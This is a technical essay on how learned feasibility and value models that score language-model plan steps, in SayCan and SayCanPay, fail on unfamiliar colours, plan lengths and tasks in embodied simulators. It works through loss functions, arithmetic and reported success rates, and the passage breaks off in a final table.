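# How learned feasibility and value models for language-model planning generalise to unfamiliar inputs in embodied environments

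## How a trained scorer grounds a language model's plan

Given an instruction such as "clear the table", a language model can write a robot's plan as a list of steps in ordinary words, and a controller turns each step into movement. The model draws on what its training text contains about how people do such tasks. That text doesn't include details of the robot's own situation, such as which doors are locked, what is within reach, and what its gripper can lift. Since 2022, researchers have tried to supply this missing information with a second model, trained on data from the robot's environment, that scores each step the language model suggests.

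The language model proposes steps, and a trained scorer evaluates them. The scorer can be a feasibility model, which estimates whether the agent can carry out a step in the current situation, or a value model, which estimates how much the step helps towards the goal. In an embodied environment, the agent has a real or simulated body that moves through a space and handles objects. The scorer "grounds" the plan by tying it to the facts of the agent's particular environment.

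Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt (2023), in *SayCanPay*, illustrate the arrangement with a puzzle from BabyAI, a simulated world of rooms on a grid. The agent shares a room with a red key and a green ball. A purple box lies in the next room, behind a locked door, and the ball blocks the door. The agent can hold one object at a time, and its instruction is to pick up the box. The proposer offers four first steps, which receive these scores:

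| Candidate first step | Proposer | Feasibility | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick up red key | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| pick up green ball | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| toggle (open) red door | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| done task | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The proposer gives the four candidates nearly equal scores, although two of them make no sense at this point. The feasibility model removes those two. Feasibility does not settle whether to pick up the key or the ball, since the agent could do either. The value model correctly scores the ball higher, at 0.25 to the key's 0.22, but a change of little more than 0.03 in one score would have reversed the order.

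The full plans show what each score contributes. With the proposer alone, the agent moves the ball and then reaches for a box still behind a locked door. Adding the feasibility model produces a plan that works in nine steps: the agent takes the key, puts it down to free its hands for the ball, moves the ball and goes back for the key. With the value model as well, the agent moves the ball first and finishes in seven steps.

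### Impossible steps and wasteful steps

Hazra and colleagues trace impossible steps to two sources. A language model may lose track of the state of the world and produce a plan that has the robot take milk from a closed fridge. Or its general knowledge may not match the environment, so that the plan calls for a remote control when the heater has only a knob. The survey *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of a model that is asked to clean a room and proposes fetching the vacuum cleaner without checking that there is one. Wasteful steps arise because a model that picks the most plausible next step ignores the extra work that step may cause later. For example, it may have the robot pick up a key in front of a locked door because that is a plausible step, even if it makes the plan longer.

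Models have improved a great deal since these diagnoses, but they still often write plans with infeasible steps. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) had language models write complete plans for 100 cooking tasks and ran the plans in a symbolic kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. At least one step had unmet preconditions in 66% of the plans by Gemini 3 Flash, 74% of those by GPT-5.4 and 85% of those by Claude Opus 4.6. The rate per step is much lower, roughly one in ten to one in fifteen, because the tasks averaged about 27 actions and one bad step is enough to spoil a plan.

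For sliding-tile puzzles, by contrast, Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, put the whole board and the rules into the prompt and asked for a full list of moves. Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 each produced 960 plans in the main test, and every plan reached the goal without an illegal move. However, many plans were longer than necessary. On boards with a shortest solution of 40 moves, the ratio of the shortest length to the length of the model's plan averaged 0.63, 0.60 and 0.54 for the three models. The comparison between the two experiments is loose because they used different models and tasks. Still, it is consistent with the idea that models propose impossible steps largely because they lack information about the situation, and that their plans can remain inefficient even when they have all the information.

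A step can also be executable and still ruin the goal. In one case that Lu and colleagues describe, a robot slices raw chicken on a board and later prepares salad on the same unwashed board. Every action succeeds, but no later action can undo the contamination. Between 29% and 56% of the plans by the same three models contained a silent fault of this kind. A feasibility model in the narrow sense predicts only whether a step can be executed, so rejecting such a step requires an estimate of value.

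### SayCan

The practice of scoring a language model's steps with learned estimates goes back to SayCan, the system that Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. Their robot, an arm on a wheeled base, worked in an office kitchen with a fixed list of skills such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the apple". SayCan does not let the language model write freely. It reads off the probability that the model assigns to each skill's description as the next line of the plan, and multiplies this by an estimate of the chance that the skill would succeed from where the robot is now:

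p(step advances the instruction) ∝ p(skill succeeds | current state) × p(skill description | instruction)

The formula assumes that a skill that fails makes no progress, and that a skill that succeeds makes progress with the probability that it was the right skill to choose. The language model's number is used as that probability. The robot executes the skill with the highest product, the system adds that skill to the plan, and the calculation repeats with a new camera image until "done" has the highest product. When asked for help with a spilled drink, the robot finds a sponge, picks it up and brings it to the user, whereas an ungrounded model might offer to call a cleaner.

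The estimate of success comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and reward. Ahn and colleagues gave a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if the skill had succeeded and 0 otherwise. The system learns a Q-function, which estimates the total reward to expect after taking a given action in a given state. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. Because the only rewards are 0 and 1 and they are not discounted for delay, the expected reward equals the probability of success. The Q-function is called a "value function", but in the terms above it is a feasibility model because it estimates whether the skill will succeed. The language model assesses whether that success would be useful to the person who asked.

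Of 101 instructions given in a mock kitchen, where the skills had also been trained, SayCan planned a correct sequence of skills for 84% and carried out 74%. Without the success estimates, it planned correctly for 67%. The drop was largest on the 11 instructions that tested awareness of the robot's and room's current state, where the full system planned 64% correctly and the language model alone 18%. In the real kitchen, SayCan planned 81% correctly and carried out 60%. These results are dated, since they come from PaLM, a 2022 language model, but they showed that multiplying the language model's scores by the success estimates improves planning.

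These results provide limited evidence about learned scorers because, according to an appendix, only the "pick up" skills used a learned Q-function. Navigation skills were scored by distance to the target. Placing an object always scored 1, because the language model could be relied on to suggest it only after a pick. To use the Q-values as probabilities, the team rescaled them, treating values of 0.2 and below as impossible and 0.5 and above as certain, with both limits chosen by experiment. Treating the product as a probability is therefore an idealisation, and the weight of each factor depends partly on a scale set by hand.

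Other systems soon modified this approach. Liang and colleagues describe Text2Motion, which checks candidate sequences for geometric feasibility, and Grounded Decoding, which uses a grounded model to guide the language model's output as it is generated. *FEIJOA* (Agarwal, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) places SayCan among the early planners, but its robot agent still tests every skill before moving. The agent checks preconditions and looks for a free place to stand from which the arm can reach the target. It does this using a scan of the room and the robot's dimensions, so this check needs no learned score.

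### The SayCanPay score and how it steers a search

SayCan has no term for the cost of a plan, and that is what Hazra and colleagues added. Their score for a candidate step is

score = log [ p(say) × p(can) × p(pay) ]

where p(say) is the proposer's probability for the step, p(can) the feasibility model's output and p(pay) the value model's. The form follows from splitting the probability of a whole plan into the steps already chosen, the next step and everything after it. The value model stands in for that last factor, which nobody can compute before the rest of the plan exists. In classical planning a heuristic does the same job, estimating the distance that remains so that a search need not explore every route.

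The combined score is the product of the three models' scores, so a zero from any one of them rules out a step. In the BabyAI case, the value model gave its highest score to "done task", but the feasibility model scored it zero, which made the combined score zero. But if a feasibility model wrongly scores the only correct step near zero, no plausible scores from the other two models can compensate.

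SayCanPay plans entirely in text, before the agent acts. Its scorers receive only the goal, a description of the starting situation and the list of steps so far. SayCan's robot looks at the room again after each action, whereas SayCanPay's models must infer from the words "pick up yellow key" that the agent now holds a yellow key. SayCanPay uses two language models as proposers, Vicuna with 13 billion parameters and Flan-T5 with 11 billion, with no further training and only three worked examples in the prompt. The proposer normally offers six candidates per step, and the program replaces each with the most similarly spelled entry in a list of actions the simulator recognises. That list includes actions that are impossible at the moment, so the replacement corrects the wording but doesn't make the action feasible.

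Two search methods use the score. Greedy search keeps one plan, extends it with the best-scoring next step, and never revisits a choice. Beam search over actions keeps several partial plans, three in most of the experiments. It extends each with every candidate, which makes eighteen, and keeps the three with the highest average score. When all three have ended, it selects the best. The score is averaged over the plan's length because each step adds the logarithm of a number below 1, which is negative, so a plain sum would penalise longer plans.

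Beam search can recover from a poor early score if the better plan stays among the three it keeps. But SayCanPay's running total includes the value scores of earlier steps, so an error in one of them affects the plan's total to the end. A*, the standard heuristic search algorithm, instead replaces its estimate of the remaining cost after each step.

### Training the feasibility and value models

Both scorers learn from expert plans. For most tasks, these plans came from an oracle planner, which has full knowledge of the environment. Each scorer starts from BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, and adds one layer that outputs a number.

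The feasibility model learns by contrast. For a given goal and history, it scores the step that the expert took next together with a few wrong ones: a step from another moment of the same plan, and a step from a different plan with a different start and goal. With one of each, the loss for a single example is

loss = −log [ M(right step) / ( M(right step) + M(step from another moment) + M(step from another plan) ) ]

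where M is the model's score. If all three steps score the same, the fraction is one third and the loss about 1.1. If the right step scores 0.90 and the others 0.05 each, the loss falls to about 0.1. Machine-learning researchers know this as the InfoNCE loss. In one of the printed examples the goal is a purple box behind a locked door, and the agent has just picked up the yellow key. "Toggle yellow door" has the target 1, and "pick up purple box" has the target 0.

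The value model is trained by regression to reduce the squared difference between its output and a target number. The last step of every expert plan has the target 1. The step before it has the target δ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, the one before that has δ², and so on. Steps borrowed from other plans have the target 0. A printed example gives the penultimate step a target of 0.6. With δ at 0.6, the first step of a seven-step plan has a target of about 0.05, compared with about 0.26 if δ were 0.8. These targets explain the odd score of 0.40 for "done task" in the table. In the training data that step always comes last and always receives the full reward, so the value model associates it with success even when nothing has been done yet.

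The expert plans come from three simulators. *Transporter Networks* (2020) introduced Ravens, in which a robot arm with a suction gripper works over a small table. SayCanPay uses two of the ten Ravens tasks: a version of the Tower of Hanoi, and placing coloured blocks in coloured bowls. BabyAI (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) gives the agent instructions in simplified English. The agent may have to take steps that the instruction doesn't mention, such as finding a key of the door's colour or moving an obstacle. In VirtualHome, as *VirtualHome* (2018) describes it, animated characters act out household activities in furnished 3D homes by executing short programs.

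| Task | Expert plans for training | Average steps per plan | Average number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravens, Tower of Hanoi | 800 | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| Ravens, blocks in bowls | 800 | 6.1 | 25 |
| BabyAI, picking up an object | 400 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| VirtualHome, household activities | about 800 | 5.9 | 150 |

These training sets are small. Hazra and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training plans for validation, which leaves 320 plans, or about 2,100 correct steps, for BabyAI. Everything the scorers learned about keys, doors and obstacles came from these plans or from BERT's pretraining on ordinary text.

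### Three uses of the word "affordance"

Papers in this field often call a feasibility score an affordance. The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word for what an environment allows an animal to do, and roboticists have since used it for at least three different quantities.

Hazra and colleagues define an affordance as an action that the agent can execute, much like a precondition in classical planning. For example, the agent can open a door if it holds the key and stands in front of the door. Ahn and colleagues define an affordance as the probability that a particular robot's skill will succeed. The two measures differ whenever a robot is clumsy. A can on the counter satisfies every precondition for picking it up, but a gripper that drops one can in three has only a two-thirds chance of success. Training the arm better would raise that probability without changing the preconditions.

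In computer vision, "affordance" usually refers to the part of an object to touch. *Affordance Agent Harness* (2026) represents an affordance as a map over the pixels of an image, with high values where a hand should make contact, and describes affordance as "one of the least standardized prediction targets in vision". *Visual Affordance Prediction* (2025), a survey, attributes this lack of standardization to the breadth of the original definition, and proposes that a prediction include the action and its object, the region of contact, and the pose of the gripper. A contact map helps a robot grip a mug by the handle, but doesn't help it decide whether to pick up the mug next. Scorers for language-model plans estimate whether a step can be executed and how likely it is to succeed, and results about contact maps provide little evidence about either.

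### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

Training a scorer reduces its average error over the training examples. Distribution shift occurs when the inputs it receives in use follow a different pattern from those examples. For a SayCanPay scorer, an input consists of a goal, a starting situation, a history and a candidate step, and any of these can change. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs from the training data in some stated respect. Specifying how it differs matters because a ten-step task with familiar colours and a three-step task with a new colour are both OOD but may cause quite different problems.

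Researchers test for these effects on two sets of episodes. An in-distribution split contains new episodes of the same kinds as those in the training data. A generalisation split contains episodes that differ from the training data in a chosen way. The usual measure on both is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the plan reaches the goal within the step limit. *CLIPort* (2021), for example, has two versions of its blocks-and-bowls task. Both train on the same set of colours, but one tests on those colours and the other on new ones. SayCanPay's generalisation splits include a wider range of changes, with unseen colours, extra distracting objects, more blocks, disks or rooms, and, in VirtualHome, unseen tasks. Its gains over the plain proposer were far less dependable on these splits than on the in-distribution split.

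Another widely used simulator, *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), has such a pair built in. It links a simulator of 120 household rooms to a text game of the same rooms, so that an agent can practise a chore such as heating a potato and putting it away in words before attempting it in images. One of its two test sets has 140 "seen" episodes, which are new to the agent but repeat a combination of task, object, receptacle and room from training, with the objects rearranged and altered in number and appearance. The other has 134 "unseen" episodes, which take place in rooms that were absent from training.

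The difference between two such success rates measures how much the shift lowers success only if the episodes are otherwise equally hard, and often they are not. A longer task gives the proposer more chances to leave out the right step, even if the scorer is perfect. Success can also be higher in unseen episodes. In the text version of ALFWorld's cool-and-place task, Shridhar and colleagues' best agents succeeded in 76% of the 25 seen episodes and 91% of the 21 unseen ones, though with so few episodes the difference may well be chance.

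Whether an input counts as "unseen" depends on which stage of training is meant. *LaVA-Man* (2025) reports results on Ravens without separating seen from unseen colours, on the grounds that all the models it compares had already been exposed to every colour in pretraining. Similarly, SayCanPay's scorers are built on BERT, whose pretraining text contained the names of common colours many times, but the colours held back for the generalisation split never appeared in the expert plans from which the scorers learned what makes a step possible or worthwhile.

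## What the training objective predicts about failure on new inputs

The training method makes some errors on new inputs more likely than others, even though a few hundred expert plans don't determine a scorer's output for a colour, plan length or goal that none of them contained. Part of the argument for this rests on theorems or arithmetic. The rest is inference about how a network behaves where it had no training data, and only experiments can confirm it.

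### Picking out the expert's step

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced the loss that trains SayCanPay's feasibility model, and derived the score that minimises it. For a planner with unlimited training data, that score would be

score = C × (how often the expert takes the step in this situation) / (how often the step turns up as a negative)

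*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss does not determine C, and that C can differ between situations.

This ratio does not include preconditions. Impossible steps score zero, as they should, because the expert never takes them. But possible steps that the expert never takes in that situation also score zero. The ideal score under this loss therefore mixes whether the agent can take a step with whether the expert takes it.

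The formula applies only approximately to SayCanPay, because the proof assumes that all negatives come from one distribution, while SayCanPay takes one negative from the same plan and one from a different plan. A trained network may also be far from the ideal model the formula describes. In the BabyAI example, the red key and the green ball both scored 0.96 for feasibility, although the shorter plan starts with the ball. A model that only imitated the expert would have scored the key lower, so this is some evidence that the feasibility model does more than imitate, though it is only one example.

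The two meanings differ most clearly when the order of steps is free. Suppose the goal is to put three yellow blocks in bowls, and the expert's plan has a pick and a place for each block. At the start, any of the plan's other five steps can serve as the negative, and two of them (picking up the second or the third block) are feasible. If the expert starts with a different block each time, every pick is sometimes the positive example, and the formula still ranks all three above the impossible steps. If the expert always takes the blocks in the same order, as an oracle planner that breaks ties by a fixed rule does, picking up the second block first is only ever a negative, and its ideal score is zero.

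Text-retrieval researchers use the same loss to train models that match documents to queries, and they call such cases false negatives. *ARHN* (2026) describes the effect as conflicting updates that push the model away from relevant material. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found false negatives in more than half of the training examples of one large dataset. Relabelling them across seven datasets raised ranking quality by 0.7 to 1.4 points out of 100 on one benchmark, and by 1.7 to 1.8 on another for which the models had no training data. So false negatives do modest harm in retrieval, and perhaps slightly more on unfamiliar material.

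Many negatives from a different plan have the opposite defect of being too easy. In BabyAI, a step from another episode often names an object that the current episode lacks. The model can reject the step by checking whether the object appears in the description of the starting situation, which teaches it nothing about keys or doors. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) showed that the loss has solutions that ignore some features of the input, and that the difficulty of the negatives affects which features a model learns.

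Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, observed a model learning a shortcut of this kind. They trained a retrieval model on a mixture of real passages and negatives written by a language model. During training, the average weight of a generated negative in the loss fell from 0.058 to 0.00004, because the retrieval model had learned to recognise generated text by its style. Ranking quality fell on three of four benchmarks. The parallel with SayCanPay is loose, because all of SayCanPay's steps come from expert plans, so a shortcut there would have to rely on the objects that a step names rather than on style.

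Negative examples can also come from real failures. Banerjee (2026), in *CWM*, trained a feasibility model for ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, partly on actions that the simulator had refused or that had changed nothing. On tasks from families covered in training, the model ranked the expert's action first among all valid actions in only 14.5% of steps, and in the top ten in 60%. Every competing action was also executable, so the low figure shows that feasibility alone is a weak guide to what to do next, not that the model estimated feasibility poorly.

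The undetermined factor C causes a separate problem. Dividing all the scores in a training example by ten leaves the loss unchanged, so scores of 0.09 for the right step and 0.005 for each wrong one are as good as 0.90 and 0.05. This doesn't affect greedy search, because the candidates it compares share a history and a goal, and therefore the same C. Beam search compares plans with different histories, so a plan can rank higher or lower merely because C differs. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes a more serious version of the problem in a system whose negatives are future states instead of actions. In that system the factor can vary with the action, so the highest-scoring action may not be the one most likely to reach the goal.

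### Value targets shrink as plans grow

The value model's target for the first step of a plan depends on how many steps follow it. Hazra and colleagues use a discount of 0.6 in their printed example:

| Steps in the plan | First target, discount 0.6 | First target, discount 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.078 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.0036 | 0.086 |

The BabyAI training plans average 6.7 steps, so with a discount of 0.6, few nonzero training targets are close to 0.0036, the target for the correct first step of a twelve-step plan. Many targets are exactly 0, the label for steps from other plans. A network that outputs 0 for that first step incurs a squared error of only about 0.00001, so training does very little to make it distinguish the step from an irrelevant one.

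Errors also affect training and planning differently, because squared error depends on the absolute difference between output and target, whereas the combined score is a product, in which only ratios matter. If the target is 0.0036 and the model outputs 0.02, the squared error is only 0.00027, but the step's score is more than five times too high. If the target is 1 and the model outputs 0.90, the squared error is 37 times larger, but the score is only a tenth too low. Training therefore does least to correct the value model's errors at the start of long plans, where an error of a given size changes the ranking most.

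If the value model gives every early step of a long plan the same score, often the only harm is that the value term cancels and greedy search relies only on the proposer and the feasibility model. The exception is "done task", which scored 0.40 at the start of the BabyAI example. Suppose the proposer rates "done task" and the right step equally, and the feasibility model gives "done task" 0.02 and the right step 0.90. At the start of a six-step plan, the right step scores 0.90 × 0.078 = 0.070 and "done task" scores 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008, so the planner chooses the right step. In a twelve-step plan, the right step scores only 0.90 × 0.0036 = 0.003, which is below 0.008, so the planner stops before it has done anything, even though the value model has estimated the right step's value perfectly.

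How much of this applies to SayCanPay depends on the discount. The value scores of 0.22 and 0.25 in the BabyAI example are closer to what a discount of 0.8 would give for a seven-step plan. With that discount, the right first step of a twelve-step plan would score 0.077 and still rank first by a wide margin. The arithmetic is certain for any given discount, but the claim that a network will extrapolate badly to plan lengths outside its training data is an inference.

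### How one low score overrules the rest

Multiplication gives each of the three models a veto. Suppose the proposer gives the right step 0.90 and a wrong step 0.05, while the feasibility model, faced with something unfamiliar, gives them 0.02 and 0.60. Leaving the value model aside, the products are

right step: 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018
wrong step: 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.030

and the wrong step wins. The proposer on its own would have chosen correctly, and by a wide margin. The wrong step wins whenever the scorer's preference for it, as a ratio, exceeds the proposer's preference for the right one. Here the ratios are 30 and 18. A feasibility score of 0.034 would have been enough to save the right step, so the outcome turns on differences among very small numbers. SayCan's rescaling, which set success estimates of 0.2 and below to zero, would have made the veto absolute.

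*Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) justifies multiplying the language model's score by a feasibility score. It derives a product like SayCan's from the rules of probability, except that the chance of success takes the earlier steps into account. The derivation is sound if both factors are correct probabilities. But the product has no term for how reliable each factor is on a given input, so a feasibility score for an object absent from the training plans counts exactly as much as one for a familiar object. On inputs that are new to the scorer but ordinary to the language model, adding the scorer can therefore do worse than reduce accuracy in general, and make planning succeed less often than it would with the language model alone.

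### Choosing the highest score

A planner that takes the best-scoring candidate tends to pick one whose score is too high. If a scorer wrongly gives a very high score to one bad step in twenty, independently each time, the chance that at least one of five bad candidates gets such a score is 23%. With seventeen bad candidates, as when beam search scores eighteen extensions and only one is good, the chance is 58%.

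The problem is familiar in offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour. A Q-function trained on such a record has no data on many of the actions it must later compare, and some of its estimates for them will be too high. Ordinary Q-learning spreads these errors back through earlier states, because it uses the highest estimate in the next state as part of the target for the current one. An agent that could act would try the overrated action and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't. Lin and colleagues give an example from planning in which a skill that places a dish on the table may receive a spuriously high Q-value when the robot isn't holding the dish.

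This account applies only partly to SayCanPay. Its value model learns from fixed targets, so overestimates can't spread from one estimate to another. But its planner still takes a maximum over scores, so any overestimates the model makes can affect which plan it chooses.

Since 2025, many studies, mostly of language models, have examined whether more candidates make selection better or worse. In "best-of-N" selection, a model writes N answers and a learned reward model picks one. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied this to school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On harder, less familiar reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They attribute the declines to larger pools containing more atypical answers, on which the reward model is unreliable. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) also attributes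 such declines to reward-model errors on rare answers.

Theorists disagree somewhat on how general the decline is. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-N. *Whether or Where?* (2026) finds that, if rewards are bounded and errors are independent, the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. Adding candidates may keep improving quality, stop improving it, or bring it back down to that of an answer picked at random.

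Robot experiments so far look better on average. With *PlanDiv* (2026), a robot that chose among eight candidate movements on the CALVIN benchmark avoided 30% of the failures it had with a single candidate. When the candidates came from plain resampling, it avoided 17% to 21%. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) finds that action error, measured against the true action, falls as the number of candidates grows. This is an upper limit on what selection could gain, since a scorer in use doesn't know the true action.

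Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested the effect of scoring errors directly by using a physics simulator with deliberately added errors as the scorer. Across 60 manipulation cases, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator. In some tasks, selected because they showed the effect, success fell sharply. The robot handed over a soda in five out of ten episodes with five candidates, but in only one out of ten with 75. In a separate analysis with noisy predictions of object positions, the number of chosen movements that the scorer had wrongly classified as safe rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. A simulator is not a learned scorer, but Khattar and colleagues also cite work by Bakshi and Bose (2026), in which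 planning against a learned reward cut the true return by up to 76%.

SayCanPay normally considers six candidates per step, far fewer than the numbers at which accuracy declined in the language experiments, so selection should help more than it hurts on familiar inputs. If scoring errors grow enough on unfamiliar inputs, an overrated step can be selected even among six candidates, and a wider beam search gives such steps more chances.

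### Learning from success alone

Every plan in SayCanPay's training data reached its goal, and the data contain no failed actions. The "infeasible" examples are combinations that the training procedure assembled but nobody executed. A single planner error can therefore take a test episode that started in-distribution out of the distribution. If the planner chooses a pointless step, the history then includes a step that no expert history contains at that point, and the scorers must evaluate the rest of the plan from that unfamiliar history.

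Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, describe two opposite failures of reward models trained on data like these. Some models reward behaviour that doesn't accomplish the task, and agents learn to exploit the error. Others learn to tell the expert from everyone else so well that they give low rewards to everything the agent does. SayCanPay's feasibility model resembles the second kind, because it is also trained to distinguish expert steps from other steps. This resemblance suggests, but doesn't establish, that the model will reject good unfamiliar steps more often than it accepts bad ones.

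Both failures arise partly because the training treats unlabelled examples as bad ones. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) treats them as a mixture in which an unknown share η is good, and estimates the loss on true failures indirectly:

(1 − η) × loss on failures = loss on unlabelled examples − η × loss on successes

All three losses here penalise the model for not classifying an example as a failure. *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (2020) applies a similar idea to contrastive negatives. Someone has to supply η, which the first of these works set to 0.5. In the three-yellow-blocks example, the correct value for same-plan negatives at the first step would be 0.4.

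Measuring how familiar an action is doesn't make up for a lack of failures in the training data. *DiVeR* (2026) notes that a method that selects actions for their similarity to its training data can't distinguish a familiar action that reliably fails from one that succeeds.

*Learning Compositional Behaviors from Demonstration and Language* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a version of SayCan whose feasibility network was trained on demonstrations. The test used CALVIN, which simulates a table with blocks, a drawer and a sliding door. On new tasks, this version succeeded in 24% of trials when the goal was, for instance, to put all the blocks in the drawer, and in under 2% when a block stood in the path of the sliding door. Its language model received no description of the current state beyond a list of detected objects, so the failures can't all be attributed to the feasibility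 network. A version of Text2Motion that did receive a state description succeeded in 58% of trials on the first group of tasks but never opened the blocked door. This would be expected if the demonstrations rarely showed a door jamming against a block, but the language model may instead have failed to suggest moving the block.

### Predictions for colours, lengths and tasks

New colours need not cause failures, since the rule "the key must match the door" holds for every colour and BERT's pretraining covers the words. But a network that had memorised the pairs in its training plans, yellow with yellow and red with red, would achieve the same training loss as one that had learned the general rule. If the network memorised them, its errors on a new colour will cancel as long as every candidate names that colour, but will harm planning when some candidates name familiar colours instead. The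 agent should then fail by handling familiar-coloured objects that the goal never mentioned, and should succeed less often than the proposer alone. If the proposer alone does just as badly, the scorer is not the cause of the failures.

Longer tasks will lower success regardless of the scorer. A planner that errs on 5% of its decisions completes 74% of six-step plans without a mistake and 54% of twelve-step plans. Plans that end too early, and a shrinking advantage for the full system over one that uses only the proposer and the feasibility model, would point more specifically to the value targets. Both effects should be stronger with a low discount.

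Unseen tasks are the best test of what the feasibility model has learned, because preconditions rarely depend on the goal. For example, the fridge has to be open before the agent can take out the milk, whatever the milk is for. A model that had learned preconditions would therefore keep most of its accuracy on a new household activity, while one that had learned the expert's habits would give low scores to executable steps that the expert seldom took for similar goals. The value model's targets always depend on the goal, so it should lose more accuracy than the feasibility model.

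## What happened when one experiment separated familiar from novel cases

Hazra and colleagues tested SayCanPay on familiar and unfamiliar episodes. They also ran the proposer without either scorer in every setting, to control for how much harder the unfamiliar episodes were in themselves.

For each task the team prepared three sets of episodes with no overlap. The training set taught the scorers and supplied the three worked examples in the proposer's prompt. The in-distribution split has 100 episodes. The generalisation split also has 100, or 20 for VirtualHome, and differs from the training set in these ways:

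| Task | What is new in the generalisation split |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | more disks |
| Blocks in bowls | unseen colours of blocks and bowls, and more blocks |
| BabyAI, picking up an object | distracting objects, and more rooms |
| VirtualHome | unseen household activities |

The Ravens and BabyAI simulators check automatically whether a plan has reached its goal. VirtualHome's activities are too open-ended for that, so the researchers read the executed plans and judged them by hand.

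The next table gives all the results. Each cell shows the percentage of plans that reached the goal, first on the in-distribution split and then on the generalisation split.

| Task | Language model | Search | Proposer alone | With feasibility model | With both scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Vicuna | greedy | 48 → 30 | 48 → 18 | 50 → 18 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Vicuna | beam | 54 → 27 | 68 → 34 | 70 → 34 |
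| Tower of Hanoi | Flan-T5 | greedy | 30 → 22 | 39 → 18 | 42 → 16 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Flan-T5 | beam | 38 → 26 | 50 → 26 | 50 → 26 |
| Blocks in bowls | Vicuna | greedy | 51 → 30 | 52 → 10 | 54 → 6 |
| Blocks in bowls | Vicuna | beam | 52 → 30 | 52 → 10 | 56 → 6 |
| Blocks in bowls | Flan-T5 | greedy | 96 → 94 | 96 → 26 | 96 → 18 |
| Blocks in bowls | Flan-T5 | beam | 98 → 96 | 98 → 22 | 98 → 24 |
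| BabyAI | Vicuna | greedy | 62 → 1 | 81 → 4 | 88 → 12 |
| BabyAI | Vicuna | beam | 72 → 9 | 94 → 12 | 94 → 10 |
| BabyAI | Flan-T5 | greedy | 0 → 1 | 30 → 28 | 36 → 28 |
| BabyAI | Flan-T5 | beam | 1 → 1 | 36 → 15 | 30 → 28 |
| VirtualHome | Vicuna | greedy | 32 → 10 | 49 → 15 | 52 → 15 |
| VirtualHome | Vicuna | beam | 48 → 25 | 52 → 25 | 53 → 25 |
| VirtualHome | Flan-T5 | greedy | 0 → 0 | 30 → 0 | 48 → 15 |
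| VirtualHome | Flan-T5 | beam | 30 → 5 | 41 → 15 | 50 → 25 |

### Blocks in bowls

The clearest evidence against the scorers comes from a task of placing coloured blocks in coloured bowls. With Flan-T5 and greedy search, the planner succeeded in 96% of familiar episodes, with or without the scorers. On unfamiliar episodes, Flan-T5 alone succeeded in 94%, but adding the feasibility model cut that to 26%, and adding both scorers cut it to 18%. New colours and extra blocks barely lowered the language model's own success rate, so the scorers must have steered it away from plans that would have worked. The 95% interval for the difference between 94% and 26% runs from about 58 to 78 points, so chance can't explain the gap.

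Vicuna did worse on the unfamiliar episodes even on its own, falling from 51% to 30%. It fell from 52% to 10% with the feasibility model, and from 54% to 6% with both scorers. About half of the 42-point fall with the feasibility model would therefore have happened without it.

The feasibility model caused most of the harm. It accounts for 68 of the 76 points between Flan-T5 alone and the full system, and for 20 of the 24 points with Vicuna. Beam search made little difference, which suggests that the scoring errors recurred at many steps. An isolated error would have left a good plan among the three that the search keeps.

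The size of the harm depends on the baseline. Hazra and colleagues also ran a plainer baseline, in which the language model writes its plan word by word and has no candidate steps to compare. With Vicuna, that baseline fell from 30% to 8%, about level with the 10% and 6% of the planners that used scorers, so the scorers look harmless in comparison. The better comparison keeps the search the same and changes only the score. In that comparison, the feasibility model lowered Vicuna's result from 30% to 10%.

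### The error per step behind the fall

A modest error rate per step is enough to produce a fall from 94% to 26%. Suppose that the feasibility model spoils each step with probability e, independently of the other steps, that one spoiled step ruins the plan, and that the model never rescues a plan that would have failed. For a plan of T steps,

(1 − e)^T = 26 / 94 = 0.277

Familiar plans for this task average about six steps, a pick and a place for each of three blocks. The unfamiliar episodes have more blocks, and with five blocks a plan would take ten steps. The same calculation for the other greedy results gives:

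| Comparison with the proposer alone | Error per step, 6-step plans | Error per step, 10-step plans |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, feasibility model (94 → 26) | 19% | 12% |
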